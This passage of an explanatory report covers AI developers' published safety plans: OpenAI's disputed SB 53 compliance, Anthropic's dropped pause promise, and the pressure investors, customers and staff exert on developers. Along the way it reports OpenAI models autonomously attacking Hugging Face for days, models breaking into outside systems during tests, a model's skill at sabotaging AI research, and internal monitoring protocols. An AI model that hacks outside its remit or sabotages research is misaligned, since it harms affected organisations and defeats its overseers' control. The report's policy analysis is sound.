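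OpenAI could also have argued that treating a model as High is not the same as finding that it is High, or that its internal use was not large-scale. It does not seem to have relied on either argument, perhaps because it had written in the card that it was activating the safeguards associated with High capability.

### Whose reading is better?

The words "in conjunction with" do appear in the plan's table, but in the column that describes the risks at each capability level, not the next one, which lists the safeguards. For High cybersecurity, the first risk listed is that attackers could automate their work and do much more of it. The second is that a model which also has long-range autonomy could get around OpenAI's restrictions and so undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. The safeguard column does not mention autonomy.

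OpenAI's reading fits this layout reasonably well. The safeguards are supposed to be specific to the risks beside them, and the only risk in that row involving a misbehaving model depends on autonomy, so the safeguard has little to prevent if the model can't act independently for long.

However, the safeguard column has its own conditions. Protection against misuse applies to external deployment, and protection against misalignment applies to large-scale internal deployment. If OpenAI had wanted autonomy to be a further condition, it could have added a few words there.

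Another table in the plan covers dangers that OpenAI is still researching, including long-range autonomy. One potential response it lists for autonomy is to require a "misalignment" safeguards report if a model is High in any of the main risk areas. OpenAI's defenders would point out that this entry is about autonomous models, while the Midas Project's would point out that the sentence's only condition is that the model is High.

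Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote of the passage that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". He thought OpenAI was calling its criteria ambiguous instead of admitting that it had neither followed the plan nor updated it before the release. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, another commentator Gallagher cites, also found the passage unambiguous.

The Midas Project's reading is more natural, but OpenAI's is not absurd. The timing weakens OpenAI's case more than the grammar does. OpenAI published its interpretation ten months after the plan, in the system card for the model whose compliance depended on it. The same note would have been much more convincing a month earlier. OpenAI could also have changed the plan before the release, as SB 53 allows.

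Gallagher notes that no independent body settles such disputes before a model is released. A watchdog can argue for its own reading, but only a court could make OpenAI accept it, and a watchdog cannot bring a case under SB 53.

### Did the model lack autonomy?

The dispute about wording matters less than it seems, because both readings lead to the question of whether the model can carry out tasks autonomously. An appendix to OpenAI's plan lists five kinds of argument that can satisfy the misalignment standard, and one is that the model lacks this ability. If OpenAI could establish that, it might well have met the requirement even on the Midas Project's reading.

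The evidence in the system card is thin. OpenAI wrote that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy and had relied on proxies, tests that measure something related. One was TerminalBench, which gives models practical tasks on the command line. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown long-range autonomy on these tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the conclusion.

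Some public evidence suggests otherwise. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, up from 64 percent for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI reported in the same system card that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model before release and found that it was still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

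This falls short of proof, because OpenAI defines long-range autonomy quite strictly. A model must be able to carry out a long enough series of actions to cause a High-level threat, such as a cyberattack, without a human directing it, and to trick people where the attack requires it. Looking for software bugs for many hours on a task set by experts is an impressive but narrower ability.

Mowshowitz's strongest argument is that OpenAI applied the burden of proof inconsistently. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but treated it as lacking long-range autonomy even though it had no good way to rule that out either. Consistent caution would have meant applying the safeguards. OpenAI could correctly answer that its plan leaves such decisions to its own judgment, but that discretion is much of the reason outsiders find the plan hard to enforce.

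In public, OpenAI defended itself on autonomy. It might also have argued that the model was well behaved, since the appendix accepts evidence of good values too. OpenAI's monitoring suggested that the model had little tendency toward misalignment, and Apollo Research, an outside tester, found low rates of covert deception. But Apollo also found the model substantially better at sabotaging AI research than earlier models it had evaluated.

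The Midas Project could not settle the question from the documents it had. It would have needed the full internal test results, the Safety Advisory Group's reasoning, and records of what the model did when OpenAI's staff gave it long tasks. Outsiders can test a released model, but a good result would not show what OpenAI knew on 5 February.

Mowshowitz points out that the law would in effect punish OpenAI for making a good commitment and then admitting it had not met it. A developer with a vaguer plan, or one that left the limits of its monitoring out of the system card, would have given the Midas Project much less to find.

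### What has happened since?

California's Attorney General has not said whether the office acted on the allegation. A representative told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not comment on investigations, even to confirm or deny them. Nolan reported that penalties could reach millions of dollars. Mowshowitz doubted that such a fine would matter much to OpenAI and wrote that he would not have delayed the release by even a day to avoid it.

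Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires companies to do little more than follow the plans they wrote themselves.

As of early December 2026, the California Attorney General does not appear to have brought an SB 53 case over GPT-5.3-Codex. The state sued OpenAI in November over its agents' hacking, but the caption of the state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

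The same safeguard came up again in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released attacked Hugging Face. The models reportedly operated independently for days. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* that Johnston argued the models clearly had long-range autonomy, so the misalignment safeguards should have applied even under OpenAI's interpretation.

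This allegation was stronger than February's because it did not depend on the disputed phrase. It left open whether the safeguards had failed or OpenAI had never put them in place. The attack also does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, had the same ability five months earlier.

The attack also started an argument about wording. Several experts thought the models had reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Johnston agreed on a plain reading, but noted that OpenAI might be able to dispute this. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown software flaws "of all severity levels", and nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the flaws in this attack were serious enough to meet that standard.

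Under the plan, a model can also qualify as Critical, regardless of severity, if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. The argument would then be about whether the attack was novel, how well defended Hugging Face was, and how specific the models' instructions were. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical, and promised a technical report after its own review.

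It has also become less clear which of OpenAI's promises the law covers. In February Nolan described the commitments in the Preparedness Framework as legally binding under California law, but in July called the same framework voluntary. OpenAI had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May, which may explain the difference. If SB 53 applies to that newer document instead, a watchdog that finds another missing safeguard will first have to show that OpenAI promised it there too.

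## Has scrutiny changed the plans or the firms' conduct?

By June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their promises to pause, and none appears to have restored what it removed. Scrutiny has probably done more to get companies to publish plans, explain revisions and answer questions than to make them keep their promises.

OpenAI and Anthropic held back some of their work in the second half of 2026, which was presumably a much bigger sacrifice than rewriting a document. But both decisions followed a run of hacking incidents, which are at least as good an explanation as criticism of the plans.

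### OpenAI's exception for rivals

OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The company previously would not release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk, as Goldman and Kahn reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). It may now release a model with High capability if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the old version also considered how a model performed with its safeguards in place.

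The most controversial addition was a clause about competitors. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

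Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that the company was signaling that nothing it said about safety was "carved in stone". Stein-Perlman is usually a harsh critic too, but in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* he approved of the clause. He did not trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its rivals, but he thought a promise to announce any adjustment was better than nothing, and that the clause might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate.

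OpenAI also stopped testing models before release for their ability to persuade and manipulate people, for example to swing an election. The new version of its plan tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. Experts disagreed about whether the change was a step backwards. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organization that fights AI-manipulated content, called it a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. An unnamed safety researcher from outside OpenAI thought it was reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to test before release. Stein-Perlman also agreed with dropping the tests. Google DeepMind has since added manipulation to its own plan.

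Other removals were easier to criticize. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, noticed that the new version no longer required tests of fine-tuned models. He wrote that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was glad that it had updated the plan. OpenAI had also promised in the old version that qualified outsiders would audit the test results, but it now promises outside review only when it thinks a release warrants it. Stein-Perlman said that OpenAI had ignored both promises while they were in force, and called the new wording on outside review "weaker but more honest".

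Overall, he called the new plan "clearly better" but "totally inadequate". One improvement was that it addressed the danger of a misaligned model inside the company, which the old plan covered in a single sentence. The revision also gave watchdogs a new promise to check, and ten months later the Midas Project accused OpenAI of omitting the promised safeguard.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

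Anthropic made a bigger change. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened by describing the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. An earlier version, which PC Gamer quotes in *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, said the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's safety procedures fell behind.

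Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced this with two lists. One contains what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, and the other contains recommendations for the whole industry. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic still says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its remaining promises to delay a model depend on its competitors. They apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace or greatly speed up top research teams:

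| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor soon will | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models can make strong arguments for their safety | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |

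The table leaves out the situation that worries Anthropic most, in which a careless competitor is close behind. In that situation, the company says it would "strongly consider" pausing, but does not commit to it.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. It argued that if one careful developer stops and the others carry on, the careless ones set the pace. It had also found that tests rarely settle whether a model is dangerous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Governments had moved slowly, and Anthropic might need security measures that no single company could put in place. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, added in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that protecting models from state-backed attackers in time could have required a years-long pause.

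The old promise was never absolute. According to GovAI, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a catastrophe. The 2024 version widened this exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. But the exception was in a footnote, and many readers thought the promise was binding. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

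The timing of another change looks worse. The old policy required Anthropic to make a case that it had dealt with the risk of misalignment once a model could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its log of policy updates that its latest model had not reached this threshold, but that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, the new policy abolished the threshold and kept only a much higher one. After OpenAI's revision in 2025, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology had warned that it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their models came closer to posing them.

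Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by its latest model that same day, and Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for about a year, so the company probably did not rewrite the whole policy to avoid one threshold.

The press mostly described the new policy as a retreat. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* led with the dropped pledge. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some now considered such commitments worthless.

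In April 2026, after readers pointed out unclear wording, Anthropic published version 3.1 of its policy. The new version stated more clearly that the company remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, which is not a promise to pause. Anthropic said the revision did not significantly change the policy.

### Were some of the changes honest corrections?

GovAI's researchers disliked Anthropic's new policy at first but later came to view it more favorably. In their view, Anthropic had three options if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. It could pause and fall behind. It could formally keep its promise to pause but use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that each model added only a little risk. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the third option, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely.

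In return, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the overall danger from its models and its reasons for going ahead, and a roadmap of safety goals. It has kept to this so far. A *Risk Report* (2026) came out in August, six months after the first. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company completed a goal almost three months early. The goal was to find ways around its own safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty program combined. But Anthropic sets these goals and judges for itself whether it has met them, and it says they are not hard commitments.

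Karnofsky says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious policy in 2023 if he had known that people would treat any later loosening as dishonorable. If outsiders punish every weakening, whatever the reason, companies will promise less from the start, much as cautious lawyers will advise them to under SB 53. Karnofsky works for Anthropic and is defending his own project, but critics should take his argument seriously because the incentive he describes is real.

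Under this argument, though, a company can win praise for making a strict promise and again for its candor in withdrawing it, without ever having done what it promised. OpenAI's old promise of outside audits seems to be an example. Anthropic's case is less clear, because its old policy did lead it to build expensive safeguards before it dropped the parts it thought it couldn't carry out.

### Four companies retreat

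In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI found that some companies had made their commitments weaker or less specific without clear justification. It argued that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat unless the company publishes a log of its changes and the reasons for them. SaferAI also warned that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let them all lower their standards together.

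Anthropic did fairly well by the first of these tests in 2026, since it keeps a public log and explained the rewrite at length. The log also shows less noticeable changes, which makes retreats easier to see but doesn't make the company reconsider them. For example, Anthropic's main security standard had explicitly exempted only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state from the attackers it had to stop, but version 2.2 exempted all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The change took effect in the same month that Anthropic first applied the standard to a model.

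SaferAI's second worry had largely come true by July 2026. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached danger thresholds, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" that had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

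Google DeepMind and Meta had expanded their plans in other ways. Google DeepMind added sections on manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. Meta described in more detail how it identifies risks and how they could lead to harm, and added provisions on losing control of a model. Yet the institute told Google DeepMind to "reverse the backsliding on pause commitments", and could not tell which body in the company could halt a release without the executives' agreement. Semafor reports that Google DeepMind's chief executive, like Anthropic's, had suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

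This resembles what happened with the food companies, which improved their policies more than their conduct.

### What have critics got in return?

The number of companies with a published plan rose from three in August 2024 to twelve by December 2025. Outside pressure probably contributed, but most of the twelve had also promised at Seoul to publish one. Regulation is an obvious alternative explanation for the more recent improvements. The Future of Life Institute itself notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller plans as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached.

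Companies have also become more willing to answer raters' questions. Five of the nine companies in the July 2026 index completed the institute's survey, which at first drew little or no interest. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He may well be right, but he has an interest in saying so. Answering the survey is also an easy way for a company to improve its grade.

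Meta published a better plan and rose from sixth to fourth place, the clearest improvement in the index, though its grade was still a D+. It would have gained one of those two places without improving, because xAI fell from fourth to seventh in the same edition.

The top grades have hardly changed since the previous edition. Outside the safety plans, the institute found that all four leading companies had gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models, which its reviewers saw as a growing risk. If companies mainly wanted better grades from this panel, they would probably have tightened those bans instead.

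### Do companies keep voluntary promises?

The best study of this question covers an earlier set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments that sixteen companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024 on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked them against what each company had published by the end of 2024.

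The average score was 54 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google and Meta, took the top six places. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where they averaged 17 percent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they could not find public evidence that a company had done something, so these figures do not mean that companies broke almost half their promises. A company might have good reasons not to describe its security. Several of the companies also do little model development and have few weights to protect, so some of the promises did not fit them well. But a company could get full marks for something it was already doing. The researchers point out that public information does not show whether the commitments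 changed what the companies did.

Companies' own reviews can reveal lapses that outsiders would be unlikely to find. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not fully followed its policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some of its tests had not used basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the time allowed between tests from three months to six, saying that rushed tests were less useful. A critic could say that Anthropic relaxed a requirement after failing to meet it, although the delay was short.

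### Two slowdowns in 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that its unreleased model Astra might have reached Critical, the highest level in its plan. It had concluded this only the night before. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its plan required.

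Eleven days later, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that for two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run and a significant amount of other work on Astra were still on hold. Its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. If staff could not dismiss one of the most serious alerts within 30 minutes, they were supposed to pause the activity.

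OpenAI took some of these expensive precautions because of its published plan, which is probably the best evidence so far that such a plan can restrain a developer. OpenAI slowed Astra's training but did not halt it completely, since some of it met the new security requirements and could continue. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model was Critical and described the stronger safeguards it would need for release.

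OpenAI also said in August that it would "evolve" the plan. The existing version did not specify the safeguards for a Critical model, as Stein-Perlman had complained in 2025. OpenAI wanted an approach that went beyond this plan and covered both training and release. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which explains how it isolates models during research, monitors them inside the company and guards against misuse after release. It does not appear to have published the new plan by early December, so it is unclear whether that plan will be stricter.

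The press linked the rewrite to the attack on Hugging Face, as in Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI cited the attack as one reason, along with Astra's test results and rapid progress in its research. But it told reporters that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI was also under political pressure. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website, reports that Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own and that members of Congress were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill.

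That month, the Financial Times also reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which also proposes principles for AI laws. The pause came nine months after Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. Critics of the February rewrite can still reasonably say that they wanted a pause the company could not end whenever it liked.

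### Why is the effect of scrutiny so hard to measure?

Suppose an agency publishes the pollution figures of half of 22,000 factories, chosen at random, and keeps the rest secret. A year later it compares how much pollution changed in the two halves. Pollution also changes for many other reasons, so suppose the yearly changes have a standard deviation of 50 percentage points across factories. The standard error, which measures how much the difference between the halves would typically vary by chance, is then 50 × √(1/11,000 + 1/11,000), or about 0.7 points. If publicity cuts pollution by 10 points, the agency will easily detect it.

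Now suppose a rater does the same with nine AI developers, grading four and ignoring five, and the developers' conduct varies just as much on a similar scale. The standard error is then 50 × √(1/4 + 1/5), or about 34 points.

| | 22,000 factories | Nine AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Groups compared | 11,000 and 11,000 | 4 and 5 |
| Standard error of the difference | 0.7 points | 34 points |
| Smallest difference that would clearly stand out from luck | About 1.3 points | About 80 points |

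There are too few developers to detect a real effect of 10 points, and better statistics would not help much.

The real evidence is harder to interpret than this example because the Future of Life Institute grades all of the leading developers, leaving no ungraded group for comparison. The companies also copy each other. GovAI worried in early 2026 that others would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises. If they did, the four retreats from pausing are closer to one decision than to four. More years of data would add observations, but models and laws change so quickly that the later years may not be comparable.

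The evidence therefore has to come from individual cases. A case would be convincing if critics named a specific problem, the company fixed it soon afterwards, no law or accident gave it another reason to, and someone inside the company confirmed that the criticism influenced the decision. Anthropic's clarification in version 3.1 meets most of these conditions, but it was a very small change.

OpenAI's new monitoring is a much bigger change, but its cause is much less clear. In February 2026 the Midas Project complained that OpenAI reviewed its coding model's actions inside the company only after they happened. By August OpenAI was aiming to raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting suspicious activity, and had extended its monitoring to far more of its work. This is closer to what the Midas Project had wanted. But OpenAI announced the change within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, six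 months after the complaint, so the attack is the more likely cause. The complaint may still have influenced which safeguards OpenAI chose.

Karnofsky provides the best inside evidence. He believes that Anthropic made its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons than it would have without something like its Responsible Scaling Policy. The work involved many departments with other priorities, and the policy gave them a shared goal. He had expected such policies to work partly because a company would be embarrassed to fall short of a standard it had publicly set for itself. This reputational pressure comes from publishing the plan, and it might have worked nearly as well if nobody had ever graded the plan.

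Scrutiny may also have stopped some companies from weakening their plans without outsiders knowing, since a company that considers a change and decides against it leaves no edit for a tracker to find. Karnofsky, who spent about a year pushing for the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, complains that people treated the policy as a "sacred cow". Fear of the reaction may have been one reason the rewrite took that long.

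## What leverage do critics and developers have over each other?

Bad publicity harms an AI developer only if people act on it. Investors can sell their shares, customers can switch, staff can leave and politicians can pass laws. All four groups put pressure on developers in 2025 and 2026, but they were seldom reacting to the published safety plans. Developers can push back with lawyers, money for election campaigns and control over much of the information critics need, while many critics work for very small nonprofits.

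### Ninety pages of warnings

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. American law requires a company that does this to file a registration statement, called an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In it, the company must describe the main risks of buying its shares, and investors who lose money can sue if it left out something important.

The risk section of Anthropic's S-1 ran to 69,800 words, while Meta's risk section ran to 15,600, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic warned that its models' abilities might advance faster than its safety measures. It also admitted that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people had already got around them, as quoted in *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports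 that the company doubted the whole insurance industry could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

The filing also contained news about Anthropic's safety plan, which has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic amended the filing on 2 November to warn that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In another amendment eight days later, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Anyone following the plan therefore got two dated updates in a document where a misleading statement could lead to a lawsuit.

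A company writes an S-1 for potential investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that Anthropic had said little about the risks to everyone else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company was trying to sound as normal as possible, and that it played down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

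Investors were not put off. Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, more than any company had raised by going public (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The next day the shares opened at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026).

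Anthropic's listing showed very little about whether safety measures raise or lower a company's value. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* reports that some people in the industry had hoped it would. The warnings had been public for three weeks when Anthropic set the price, so the first-day jump was not a reaction to them. Buyers were also looking at a company whose quarterly revenue had grown twelvefold in a year.

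Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* puts Anthropic's value at around $4 billion in September 2023, when it first promised to pause if its safety measures fell behind. It was worth about 500 times as much at its debut, nine months after it dropped the promise. Dropping the promise evidently did not deter investors, though nobody knows what the company would have been worth if it had kept it.

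### What investors did for mine safety

Mining provides better evidence that investors can make companies safer. The 2010 Dodd-Frank Act required mine owners that report to the SEC to include their safety records in their financial reports. According to Ogletree's *Final Rule*, they must do this quarterly and annually, and must report some enforcement actions within four days.

The federal mine-safety agency already published all this information, so the law only moved it to a place where investors were more likely to see it. In *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) measured what the financial reports added by comparing mines whose owners reported to the SEC with mines whose owners did not. The same inspectors visited both groups, and both groups' records were public, so if safety improved more in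 the first group after 2010, the financial reports were a likely reason.

Mines covered by the new rule received about 11 percent fewer citations for safety violations than they otherwise would have. In a conference version of the study, Christensen, Floyd and colleagues reported a similar fall in injuries, while Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* gives a figure of 13 percent. The mines also seem to have become less productive, which suggests that the owners actually changed how they worked.

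The researchers attribute this to more investors becoming aware of safety problems. An early version of the study, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, found that a company lost 0.39 percent of its value on average when it disclosed that an inspector had found an imminent danger at one of its mines.

The comparison isn't perfect. Congress passed the rule a few months after an explosion killed 29 people at a West Virginia mine owned by a listed company, and the disaster and the attention it got may have made other listed owners more careful. The study is still much stronger evidence than anything available on AI companies, because it covers many mines and has a reasonable comparison group.

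If a safety failure reduced Anthropic's value at its debut by the same 0.39 percent, its shareholders would lose nearly $8 billion. There is no reason to expect the same percentage, but even a tiny drop would cost far more than SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation.

The mine owners' disclosures also worked because they passed on the findings of government inspectors, who had gone into the mines and written down what was wrong. No inspector issues citations to AI developers, so investors mostly get the company's own account of what might go wrong. The SEC does not check whether that account is right, and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has passed judgment on the document's accuracy or adequacy. A rule like the one for mines could make listed AI developers repeat their SB 53 incident reports to investors,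 but California keeps those reports confidential.

### Can shareholders outvote the founders?

Shareholders who dislike a company's safety record can also keep their shares and vote. At Anthropic, however, the seven founders can outvote all other shareholders combined on most matters, because they control a special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board, but Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

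This arrangement also protects Anthropic from shareholders who want it to spend less on safety. As a public benefit corporation, it must weigh their financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The founders can therefore ignore investors who want either more or less spending on safety, and whether that is good depends on what the founders want.

Founders also control a majority of the votes at Meta and at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Shareholders at both have proposed more reporting on AI, mainly on misinformation and the use of personal data. The proposals failed, and would have failed even if nearly every outside investor had supported them. They also had little to do with catastrophic risk, so their failure is weak evidence of what investors think about safety plans.

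### Why do customers leave?

The clearest boycott of an AI developer so far was over military use of AI. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. OpenAI then made its own deal with the Pentagon. On 28 February, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295 percent from the day before, according to the analytics firm Sensor Tower. Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, went to the top of Apple's US app chart.

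That figure measures a one-day jump in departures, not the share of users who left. ChatGPT had around 900 million weekly users at the time. The boycott still had some effect. Within days, OpenAI added clearer limits on domestic surveillance to the contract, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

Four days before the wave of uninstalls, Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause. People angry enough to switch chatbots over ethics therefore moved to a company that had just weakened its safety plan. Most had probably never heard of the plan, and the change to it was harder to explain than a dispute about surveillance and autonomous weapons.

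Business customers matter more to Anthropic than individual app users. According to Rijo, about 250 customers each brought in more than $10 million in the year to September 2026, and more than 1,900 each brought in over $1 million. If even a few dozen of the largest had objected to the weaker plan, Anthropic would have had to listen, but there is no sign that they objected. The company reported net revenue retention of about 900 percent, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier.

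Anthropic's growth slowed sharply in the third quarter of 2026. Its revenue rose 47 percent from the previous quarter, after rising 144 percent in the second. Mowshowitz blames models that people disliked, strong competition from OpenAI's Astra, problems with how long Anthropic kept customers' data, and possibly the summer season. Safety worries may also have played some part, since Anthropic's models had broken into outside companies' systems during tests, but the simplest explanation is that customers buy the model that works best for them.

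The Department of War, the most powerful customer to punish a developer, did so because the developer was too strict. After the dispute in February, it also designated Anthropic a national security risk. In August a federal court largely sided with Anthropic and ruled that the government had retaliated against it, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Nolan reports that Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company warned investors that the fight could damage its reputation whatever the outcome, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

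### Staff who speak up

Staff can judge a safety plan better than customers can, and a developer can't easily replace its best researchers. Staff have also won the clearest victory. In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that people leaving OpenAI had to sign an agreement never to criticize the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed, and within about a week the company was releasing former staff from the agreements. The complaint was specific and easy to fix, and OpenAI needed to keep hiring.

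Staff have had less visible success when they ask for major concessions. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, a former employer, of "gambling with our lives" by racing toward AI that improves itself. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon's comments and put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, but said the risk from current models was low.

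Anthropic replied by pointing to its tests for dangerous abilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. A published plan thus also gives the company something to cite when people accuse it of recklessness. The defense was slightly awkward here because Coxon's complaint was about racing and Anthropic had removed its firmest promise to stop. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes itself as a "voluntary framework".

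Coxon and Hubinger had some extra leverage because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. According to The State of AI, if Anthropic's filing described the danger in its own researchers' words, any plaintiff's lawyer or hostile senator could quote it against the company. If the filing used milder words, a senior employee would be publicly contradicting what Anthropic told investors. Anthropic resolved this by writing that people "within our organization" had raised concerns about existential risk, which is accurate but leaves out how likely they think it is.

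Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November, two months after Coxon resigned, but nobody has shown that the resignation influenced the decision. Hubinger said all this in public and still works at Anthropic, which suggests that the company tolerates a fair amount of dissent. OpenAI's staff may feel less safe, because the company fired three safety researchers in October over how they handled sensitive information.

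Staff also have a financial reason to keep quiet. Many are paid partly in shares, so an employee who persuades investors that the company is dangerous will lose money.

### Politicians can push either way

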